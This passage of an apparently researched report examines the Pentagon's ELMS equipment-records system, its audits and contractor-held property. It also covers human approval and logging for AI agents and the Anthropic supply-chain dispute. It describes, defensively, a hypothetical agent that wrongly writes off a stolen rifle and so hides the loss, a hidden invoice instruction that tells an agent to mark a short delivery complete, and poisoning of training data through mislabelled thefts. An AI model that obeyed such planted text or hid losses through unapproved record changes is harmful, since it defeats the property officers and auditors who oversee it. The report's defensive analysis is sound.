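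An Air Force official told GAO that the service plans to move equipment from D035 to DPAS, which has fields for descriptions and serial numbers. The plan was not final in February 2026. The move would remove the cause of the six ambiguous matches, but only once someone filled in the new fields. If the Air Force copied Standard Aero's 1,085 records as they were, about 500 would probably contain errors, and ELMS would look less accurate than it does now.

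The move may also take years. The Air Force told GAO that it was working on adding serial numbers to D035 itself, which would make little sense if the equipment were about to be moved out of that system. The Air Force says it doesn't use D035's equipment data in its financial statements, so pressure to pass an audit may not speed up the move much.

### A weakness known since 2001

Auditors first reported in fiscal year 2001 that the Pentagon could not properly account for government property held by contractors. They classed this as a material weakness, a fault in financial controls serious enough that a large misstatement might not be prevented or caught in time. The Pentagon planned to correct it by the end of fiscal 2005. It then postponed the date seven times, most recently to fiscal 2026, according to the DoD Inspector General's November 2025 audit.

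Nobody knows how much of this property there is. In 2014 the Pentagon estimated that it was worth at least $220 billion, and it has never updated that figure, which GAO considered much too low. Leidos says everything in ELMS is worth $140 billion. Unless the 2014 estimate was far too high, much of the property must be recorded in other systems or not at all.

The Pentagon's plan to fix the weakness relies on the GFP Module, the shared online tool where contractors confirm what they have received. In 2019 the Pentagon suggested that the military services connect their property systems to it. Since January 2024 a standard contract clause has required contractors to report in the module, but the Pentagon never ordered the services to use it for their own inventory management. Of the systems the services used, still only DPAS had a direct connection, so staff using the others had to enter the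 data by hand.

The services understandably did not make the connection a priority, because their own auditors had found other faults and never named the lack of a connection as a cause. The Army planned to track the property with its own tool. The Air Force was still trying to identify all the contractors that manage its stock.

The Navy argued that other solutions could work until its new business system is ready. It said it had reconciled $8.9 billion of property with its 12 largest suppliers and found a difference of $29 million, or about 0.3 percent, across the inventory it tested. These are the Navy's own figures, and a small difference in the total can hide larger errors that cancel out. But they suggest that careful checking can produce good records without a direct connection.

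Connecting record systems can also copy errors from one to another. The DoD Inspector General found that the Pentagon had no guidance for checking whether the property contractors enter in the GFP Module exists or whether the list is complete.

The existing connection is an advantage for DPAS, and Leidos probably deserves some of the credit. But the inspector general assessed the Pentagon's plan and did not test any DPAS records, so the audit adds nothing to GAO's evidence that the records are accurate.

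In response to the audit, the Pentagon's acquisition office agreed to tell the services in writing that they must use the GFP Module, and the Air Force agreed to connect its systems. The Navy disagreed with the recommendation to require a direct connection, although its new system is supposed to have one. The Army sent only an unsigned reply with no comment. The ELMS loan exchange was added in August 2026, nine months after the audit.

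ELMS could also take on more Army property. The Army plans to retire all its systems for tracking contractor-held property except DPAS, but it isn't clear where the retired systems' records will go.

### The F-35's missing spare parts

F-35 spare parts are an example of property missing from the official system meant to record it. Two main contractors manage and distribute the parts, which belong to a shared pool.

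Although ELMS is now the F-35's official property system, auditors found in fiscal 2025 that the Pentagon had not entered some of the program's assets in its system of record. *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), a guide from the Pentagon's inspector general, lists the estimated value of the program's spare parts and equipment as "undetermined". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon fails another audit, restates 2028 goal to finally pass* (2025) reported that the auditors could not determine the size of the resulting error in the Pentagon's accounts.

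An existence test alone would not reveal this problem, because auditors can't pick a fuel pump from a list that doesn't include it. They would have to start in the contractor's warehouse and look for each pump in the government's records, or compare those records with the contractor's list.

In June 2024, at the Navy's request, the Pentagon allowed one contractor to leave the pool's spare parts out of the GFP Module through December 2026 and use its own property system instead. The inspector general accepts that such waivers can be reasonable while a contractor prepares to use the module, but warns that the Pentagon will lose track of the property if the waivers become permanent.

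Once the government has the contractor's data, AI could help load the parts into ELMS by matching part numbers to the federal catalog and flagging prices that look wrong. It can't give the government access to records that a contractor isn't required to share in that form, or decide which partner in the program owns a pump, because those matters depend on contracts and on people who can enforce them.

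### How auditors now count the property problems

The inspector general found 26 material weaknesses in the Pentagon's 2025 accounts. According to DoW OIG, seven of them concern keeping track of assets:

- inventory and stockpile materials
- operating materials and supplies, such as ammunition and spare parts
- general property, plant and equipment
- buildings and other real property
- government property held by contractors
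- the F-35 program
- leases

The same guide also gives a total of six, because it leaves out leases when it discusses assets that auditors can physically inspect.

Contractor-held property and the F-35 program count as one weakness each, even though much of the F-35 problem involves property that contractors hold. A single weakness can also cover a few warehouses or hundreds of billions of dollars in property, so the number of weaknesses indicates little about how many records are wrong or how much property is affected.

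The number of weaknesses fell from 28 in fiscal 2024 for reasons unrelated to property records. The Pentagon resolved one involving accounts for foreign military sales and merged another with an existing one.

### The ninth failed audit and the 2028 deadline

In November 2026, the Pentagon failed its department-wide audit for the ninth year in a row. Fourteen of its 25 reporting units passed, up from 11 the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The units that passed hold 56 percent of the department's assets and 86 percent of its liabilities.

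That is progress, but it isn't good evidence that property records have improved. One of the units that passed for the first time was a fund that pays for retirees' health care. Such a fund has a lot of money and future bills to account for, but little equipment.

By law, the Pentagon must pass an audit by 31 December 2028. The Army's comptroller told Reuters in July 2026 that the service was on track, but in December 2025 the department's comptroller had written that the department would miss the goal without "a significant acceleration of its efforts", according to Breaking Defense. At that point, 929 of the auditors' 2,485 findings had no date for a fix. Sampson (2026) reported in *Watchdog flags fraud, failed Pentagon audit as defense priorities* that, days after the Pentagon failed its audit for the ninth time, the inspector general ranked a clean audit among the department's most pressing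 challenges.

The Pentagon has changed its audit method to meet the deadline. Auditors used to concentrate on controls, the routine checks that should keep records accurate. If the controls work, auditors can count a small sample and trust the rest. Now they will test the balances directly by traveling to major bases and contractors' plants, counting property and checking documents.

Auditors might count enough missiles and aircraft to approve the total on the balance sheet, even if clerks keep making the same mistakes in the records afterward. The Marine Corps first passed an audit this way in fiscal 2023, while it still had several material weaknesses, and the whole department could do the same in 2028. In *DOD Financial Management*, Khan (2026) warned Congress on GAO's behalf that the Pentagon could neglect its underlying controls for two years or more.

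The 2028 audit result, whether a pass or another failure, would therefore be weak evidence of whether Leidos had improved ELMS. A pass would be even weaker evidence about cheaper items such as the $40,000 signal generator, which hardly affect the balance sheet.

The audits may help ELMS more directly by sending people to count property. Each discrepancy they find gives a property officer a specific record to correct. Leidos could also test an AI model on these errors, if the Defense Logistics Agency allowed it.

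The Pentagon already uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI, along with its own software, to match financial records and collect documents for its audit. For the 2026 audit, officials drew data from 61 core systems through a central data platform. According to the Department of War, an independent examination found that the platform's own controls worked.

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's chief financial officer, told Reuters that passing the audit was "ultimately a time problem" and that AI lets auditors test more data. This is plausible for invoices and payments, which exist mainly as documents. AI saves less time when an auditor has to travel to a base to find equipment, such as a generator.

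### Does a better record make the military more ready?

Leidos expects its work on ELMS to directly benefit military readiness. A 2023 memo from the Pentagon's acquisition office similarly said that accounting for contractor-held property had a direct impact on readiness.

The contract would help get a broken truck repaired only if Leidos improves the software, the records become more accurate, a clerk finds a fuel pump that would otherwise have stayed lost, and a mechanic installs it. A unit would also have to need that truck.

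The contrast between D035 and DPAS is some evidence that better software leads to better records. But judging by GAO's results, the records at places like Sheppard and Eglin may have little room for improvement. Leidos could probably do more good by adding property that ELMS doesn't yet cover, or by connecting the copies that run offline.

The evidence that accurate records help people find things is stronger. Between fiscal 2019 and 2023, parts of the Pentagon reported finding more than $16 billion of property they had not been tracking, according to Khan. The Defense Logistics Agency filled about 59,000 backorders as a result of its audit work. They were worth $287 million, an average of almost $4,900 each.

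The backorder figure comes from a 2019 statement by the Pentagon's comptroller, who was responsible for the audit and had a reason to stress its benefits. Audits also involve a lot of counting by hand. The figure shows that finding lost stock can help customers, but not that AI or a new version of ELMS would find as much.

The Defense Logistics Agency similarly says that, under its wider digital strategy, a real-time view of inventory and more accurate forecasts will reduce shortages and backorders. This is reasonable, but the agency presents it as a benefit of the plan, not as a measured result.

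The claim that finding a part leads to a working truck has the least support. None of these figures shows how many of the 59,000 orders were for vehicles that couldn't run without the part. Some orders may have been for spares. A truck may also need a second part or have to wait for a mechanic.

If a unit has 100 trucks and 20 are out of service, eight of those might be waiting for parts, and for two of the eight, the part might be in a warehouse but missing from the records. Perfect records would then raise the number of working trucks from 80 to 82. If missing records were holding up ten trucks, the number would rise to 90. The software's benefit could be small or very large, depending on how much equipment is out of service because of missing records, a figure that neither Leidos nor the Defense Logistics Agency has published.

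Leidos has a better case than this chain suggests, because ELMS also handles vehicle maintenance. If the schedule shows a missed oil change a week earlier, the truck may avoid a breakdown without anyone having to find a lost part. More accurate ELMS data would also directly help commanders who rely on the Air Force's automated readiness reports know which equipment works, even if none of it was repaired.

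ELMS could also supply much of the missing evidence. It holds both stock records and repair orders, so the Defense Logistics Agency could measure how long vehicles wait for parts before and after a software change. Introducing the change at some bases first would be a better test, because waiting times also depend on budgets and suppliers. If vehicles at those bases returned to service sooner than vehicles elsewhere, Leidos would have good reason to call the benefit direct.

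## Who is responsible, and which rules and security risks apply

An AI agent may one day change entries in ELMS, but service members, civil servants and contractors will still be responsible for the property. An agent can't sign for a rifle or pay for a missing one. Usually, several of these people share responsibility for a single item.

### Who answers for a property record

The accountable property officer holds a written appointment, keeps the property book and approves removals. The custodian looks after an item and reports it if it goes missing.

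If the Air Force lends a manufacturer the $40,000 signal generator, the manufacturer becomes responsible for it too. A standard clause in federal contracts requires the manufacturer to keep its own records, count the property and report losses. The Air Force still has to keep the government's record current. According to GAO, it must record property of any value that it gives a contractor, so even a $50 cable tester needs an entry.

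To take the generator back, the Air Force program office has to bring together the contracting officer, a resource manager, a product support manager, the loan control officer and someone from Air Force Materiel Command. With so many people involved, each can easily assume that someone else has updated the record.

DLA is responsible for running ELMS, and Leidos answers to DLA for the software, but neither has to know exactly where the generator is.

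When property disappears, an investigator looks at whether someone's negligence caused the loss. Most service members and civilian employees who were at fault owe no more than one month's basic pay. An accountable officer can owe the item's full value, and so can someone who loses a weapon issued for personal use. Contractors are better protected, because the government normally bears the loss unless the contractor is insured for it or its managers acted in bad faith.

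### An agent that writes off a stolen rifle

Suppose an armory's property book lists 200 rifles and a count finds 199. The property officer tells an AI agent to find out why. The agent finds that a repair depot has a rifle whose serial number is one digit different from the missing rifle's. It infers that a clerk mistyped the number and that the missing rifle is at the depot, so it drafts an entry to remove the rifle from the armory's book as transferred.

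In fact, the depot's rifle belongs to another unit, and someone has stolen the missing one. If the entry goes through, the book and the count will both show 199 rifles, and nobody will have a reason to look for the stolen one.

The first safeguard against this mistake should be separate roles, so that the agent can propose a removal but a person has to approve it. ELMS already works this way for some transfers and disposals. A second AI agent would be a poor substitute for the person, because it would read the same records and could easily reach the same wrong conclusion.

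Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 removals and 20 are wrong. An approver who catches 90 percent of the mistakes lets two through. A second, equally careful approver who checks independently would reduce that to an average of one mistake in every five batches of 1,000. But if both approvers read only the agent's summary, the second will catch almost nothing the first missed. Both should see the depot's receipt and a photograph of the serial number before they see the agent's conclusion.

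Limited permissions would help if the approvers were careless. The agent's account could let it read weapon records and draft changes but never post them. For cheaper property, DLA could cap the number of changes the agent makes in a day, so that a wrong rule affects 50 records instead of 50,000. ELMS itself has to enforce these limits, because a model can misread or ignore a written instruction not to remove weapons.

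A log lets an auditor reconstruct what happened. It should list the records the agent read, the old and new values, the version of the model and the person who approved the change. The agent needs its own user account, since a log that shows only the property officer's name would hide the agent's part in any mistake. The agent also must not be able to edit the log. Its explanation of its reasoning can help the auditor, but models sometimes explain their actions incorrectly.

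Users can also reverse some mistaken entries, including disposals in the Materiel Management module since July 2026. A reversal restores the record, but if someone notices the error three months later, the rifle will be much harder to find.

The simplest protection is to keep a missing weapon in the property book until a person has completed the loss investigation. Military rules already call for an investigation and a report to law enforcement when a weapon goes missing. The agent could immediately mark the rifle as a suspected loss, which would start the search. DLA could be less strict about missing office chairs, where approving removals in bulk and checking a sample would probably be enough.

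If all these controls fail, the property officer who approved the removal is at the greatest risk of being held responsible. An investigator would probably ask whether the officer looked at the evidence or just clicked "approve". How far an officer may rely on an AI recommendation is unsettled, and it would be unfair to charge someone for trusting a tool that hid the evidence.

Leidos's liability depends on contract terms that neither it nor DLA has published. DLA could probably make Leidos fix a defective AI agent. But standard clauses for federal service contracts often protect a contractor from paying for government property lost after the government has accepted the work. If such a clause applies, the government would bear the cost of a lost item, such as a rifle.

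### Which rules reach the contract

Some rules apply directly to DLA as a government agency but apply to Leidos only through the contract. The table's entries for Leidos are therefore partly inferred from standard practice.

| Rules | What they mean for a records system | Whom they bind |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Adopt AI quickly; allow any lawful use of it | DLA; Leidos through contract terms |
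| Pentagon AI ethical principles, 2020 | AI has to be traceable, reliable and possible to switch off | DLA; Leidos through contract terms |
| White House memos on using and buying AI, April 2025 | Test high-impact AI; protect government data; avoid dependence on one supplier | DLA; Leidos through contract terms |
| Defense cybersecurity clauses | Protect sensitive data on company computers; report intrusions within 72 hours | Leidos and its subcontractors |
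| Pentagon property rules | Keep complete, current records; count property; investigate losses | DLA and every organization that uses ELMS |
| Government property clause | Keep records of property in the contractor's hands | Contractors that hold it, including Leidos if it does |
| Federal financial management and audit rules | Show who authorized each change; keep the supporting evidence | DLA and ELMS users; Leidos for the controls it operates |

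The Pentagon's strategy puts much more weight on speed than its 2020 principles do. DLA's process for responsible AI predates the strategy. In May 2025, Roberts described a central process for tracking AI projects and bringing them closer to the 2020 principles. An AI Center of Excellence, which DLA set up in June 2024, coordinates the agency's use of AI and is supposed to ensure safeguards are in place. It is unclear how much of this has changed since January 2026.

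The White House memos exempt national security systems, but ELMS is probably not one, because the legal definition generally excludes routine business software, such as logistics software. The memo on using AI requires testing, an impact assessment and human oversight when AI is the main basis for decisions about certain important matters, including high-value property. That rule could well cover an agent that writes off weapons, but almost certainly not a tool that helps a programmer fix a date error.

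The memo on buying AI could matter more to Leidos in practice because it bars suppliers from training commercial AI models on nonpublic government data without explicit consent. Leidos or its AI supplier would need that consent before using millions of property records to improve a product for other customers.

Different cybersecurity rules apply to ELMS and to Leidos's office computers. ELMS is a government system and needs an authority to operate. A Leidos laptop that holds sensitive ELMS documents has to meet the 110 security requirements in the Pentagon's standard for contractors. If a programmer pastes such a document into an outside AI service, that service has to meet federal cloud security standards.

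The Pentagon has been phasing in a program to verify that contractors meet these requirements. In its first year, companies could mostly assess themselves. Outside certification was due to become the norm for new contracts involving sensitive data on 10 November 2026, about ten weeks after the ELMS contract seems to have begun. DLA may be able to add a certification requirement to the ELMS contract when it orders an option year.

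Auditors would have to test an AI agent that changes records as one of the system's controls. That could be awkward for DLA because more than 50 organizations share the system, and one badly controlled agent could cast doubt on all their records.

### How the Anthropic dispute reaches Leidos

The Pentagon can also exclude an AI supplier, as it did with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

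On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling. That period ended around 2 September, almost exactly when the ELMS contract seems to have started. On 11 September the Pentagon had not finished moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's products but expected to do so by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

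Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about them. One covers purchases for national security systems. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under that law was unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's supporting record "slim".

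The other designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and other saboteurs. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, and that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, read the law as covering only deliberate subversion by deception.

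On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) says the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November.

For now, Leidos can't build Claude into ELMS. The September ruling covers Claude in the Pentagon's information systems whether the department or a contractor installs it. The banned uses have nothing to do with tracking equipment, but the exclusion applies to the product as a whole, even for harmless tasks.

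It is less clear whether Leidos's programmers may use Claude to write code for ELMS. Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers in the California case agreed a contractor could use it that way under a general license, even for a national security system. But that concession was about the designation the California court later struck down, so Leidos can't safely rely on it for the one that still stands. In April, MeriTalk reported a stricter position, that contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere.

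Leidos could argue that code written with Claude doesn't contain Claude, but the Pentagon could reply that a coding agent sees the source code and may be able to run commands on test systems. A cautious contractor would choose another model, since a dispute over a $19 million-a-year contract could damage its much larger business with the Pentagon. Leidos's partnership with OpenAI gives it one obvious alternative, though for this work it would lose access to the Claude model that rewrote Bun in 11 days.

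Some coding tools let programmers choose among models from several companies, so to avoid Claude, Leidos would have to block it for the ELMS team and make sure that subcontractors did the same. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned in July that contractors were receiving different requests to certify their use of Anthropic's products. Leidos could probably check whether its ELMS staff use Claude, but it would be much harder to promise that none of its roughly 50,000 employees do.

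The ruling could affect other AI suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, fears that ordinary license terms could now make a company a supply chain risk. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). The government responds that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems.

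Whoever is right, designing ELMS around a single model would be unwise. Leidos could keep the model separate from the rest of the software and save a set of test cases for checking a replacement. Without those precautions, 180 days might be too short to switch models, repeat the tests and get new security approvals.

### What could go wrong with the data

A list of every truck, spare part and rifle at a base, with repair dates, could help an enemy work out which units are ready to fight or help a thief choose an armory, even though the location of one truck is rarely a secret. AI makes such a list easier to assemble, because one question to an agent with broad access could replace hundreds of searches. The main defense is to investigate unusually large requests and to let users and agents see only the records they need. For example, a planner could see how many trucks in a region are working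 without seeing their serial numbers.

Someone could also feed false data to a model. If a dishonest clerk labels dozens of thefts as typing errors, a model that learns from past corrections may start classifying missing equipment as typing errors too. DLA can reduce this risk by training the model only on cases confirmed by a physical count or a document from another source. It should also test the model on cases that the people supplying the training data can't change.

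Documents that an AI agent reads may contain hidden instructions. For example, a supplier's invoice could include an instruction to mark a short delivery as complete, in text too faint for a clerk to notice. Models can't reliably distinguish such text from their real instructions. The tool that reads the invoice is safer if it extracts only a few expected fields, such as price and quantity, and cannot change records. The number of items received should come from the receiving clerk's count.

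Stolen credentials are a more familiar danger. An attacker with a property officer's login could search the system for weapons or approve false transfers. Multifactor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful because it requires something besides the password. AI agents also need credentials, which should expire quickly and work only for the agent's own task.

Roberts told a cybersecurity conference that protecting the data fed to DLA's AI models had become a top priority. He cited multifactor authentication and the Pentagon's zero-trust design, which checks every request, even from inside the network. DLA also relies on contract clauses that make its main contractors responsible for their subcontractors' security, according to GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO*.

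These measures are a sensible foundation, but they are better at keeping intruders out than at stopping an agent that follows a hidden instruction, because that agent has logged in properly and may have permission for every step it takes. DLA has not published how it would deal with this problem in ELMS.

### How quickly DLA should let AI change records

"Don't wait for perfect," Roberts told a logistics conference in February 2026, because DLA already makes decisions with imperfect data, according to Mahoney. Clerks make mistakes too, and delay leaves existing errors in place. A model that finds some of those errors could improve the data for later models.

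DLA's leadership is also under pressure to move quickly. Its director, Lt. Gen. Mark Simerly, wants AI to help predict supply chain problems, and cites geopolitical instability, ongoing operations and tight budgets as reasons for change. The agency's fiscal 2027 guidance calls for expanding established programs while rapidly introducing new tools, according to *DLA Releases FY 2027 Guidance Focused on Digital Backbone, Supply Chain Modernization* (Jamison, 2026).

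The argument for using imperfect data is strongest when AI only gives advice, because a wrong flag wastes only the time it takes to check. But if an agent wrongly removes an item from official records, it can hide a loss, which is a good reason to prove the agent reliable before allowing it to change them.

Showing that an agent's error rate is very low takes thousands of checks. If an agent proposes 3,000 removals and checks of all of them find no mistakes, DLA can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 0.1 percent, assuming that future cases are similar. Even at that rate, 10,000 removals could include ten mistakes. If each check took half a day because someone had to look for the item in person, the 3,000 checks would take one person almost six years.

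DLA can automate different parts of ELMS at different speeds. AI could start flagging suspicious records and drafting corrections now, and people's decisions on those drafts would provide evidence of how often it is right. DLA could then let agents that have been accurate make small, reversible changes, such as correcting the format of a part number. A person should keep making decisions about missing rifles, even if the agent has never been wrong, because those cases are probably too rare to provide thousands of tests.
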